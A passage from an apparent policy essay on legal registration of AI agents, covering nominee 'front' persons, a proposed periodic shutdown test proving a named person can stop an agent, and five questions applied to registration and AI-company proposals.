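Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, were already doing something similar in the 1990s, when they lent their names to thousands of British companies. An English court eventually disqualified one man who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. He had known almost nothing about the businesses and could not have repaired the harm they did.

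Unlimited liability, as in Argentina's bill, would not prevent this if the promoter has no money. The threat of prison might deter some people from taking the job, but those who accept may be desperate or not understand what they have signed.

A legislature could instead require a direct test of control. Delaware's applicants only have to swear that they can terminate their agent. A stricter scheme could make the named person stop the agent for a few minutes every three months while the registrar watched, and suspend the registration if the test failed. It could also limit how many agents one person may represent, since nobody can supervise 1,300 companies. Someone paid to act as a front could still pass by pressing a button on somebody else's instructions, but the regulator would then know the name of at least one person able to stop the agent.

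### The five questions applied to these proposals

1. Registration duties would begin when an agent started doing business. The duties of an AIC begin when somebody forms it, so they are entity-based and do not cover an agent that stays outside the scheme.
2. The duty-bearer would be the person named on the register, the company or, under the third group of proposals, the agent itself. Hadfield's approach would add the businesses that must check registration.
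3. A court could reach a registered person, or an AIC through its registered agent. It could reach an unregistered agent only through its assets or the businesses that deal with it.
4. A named person can comply if they can actually stop the agent. A paid front may be unable to, unless the law tests that power.
5. Suspending a registration works where businesses check it, and compulsory capital or insurance would pay victims. Dissolving a company is weak against a group that keeps forming new ones.
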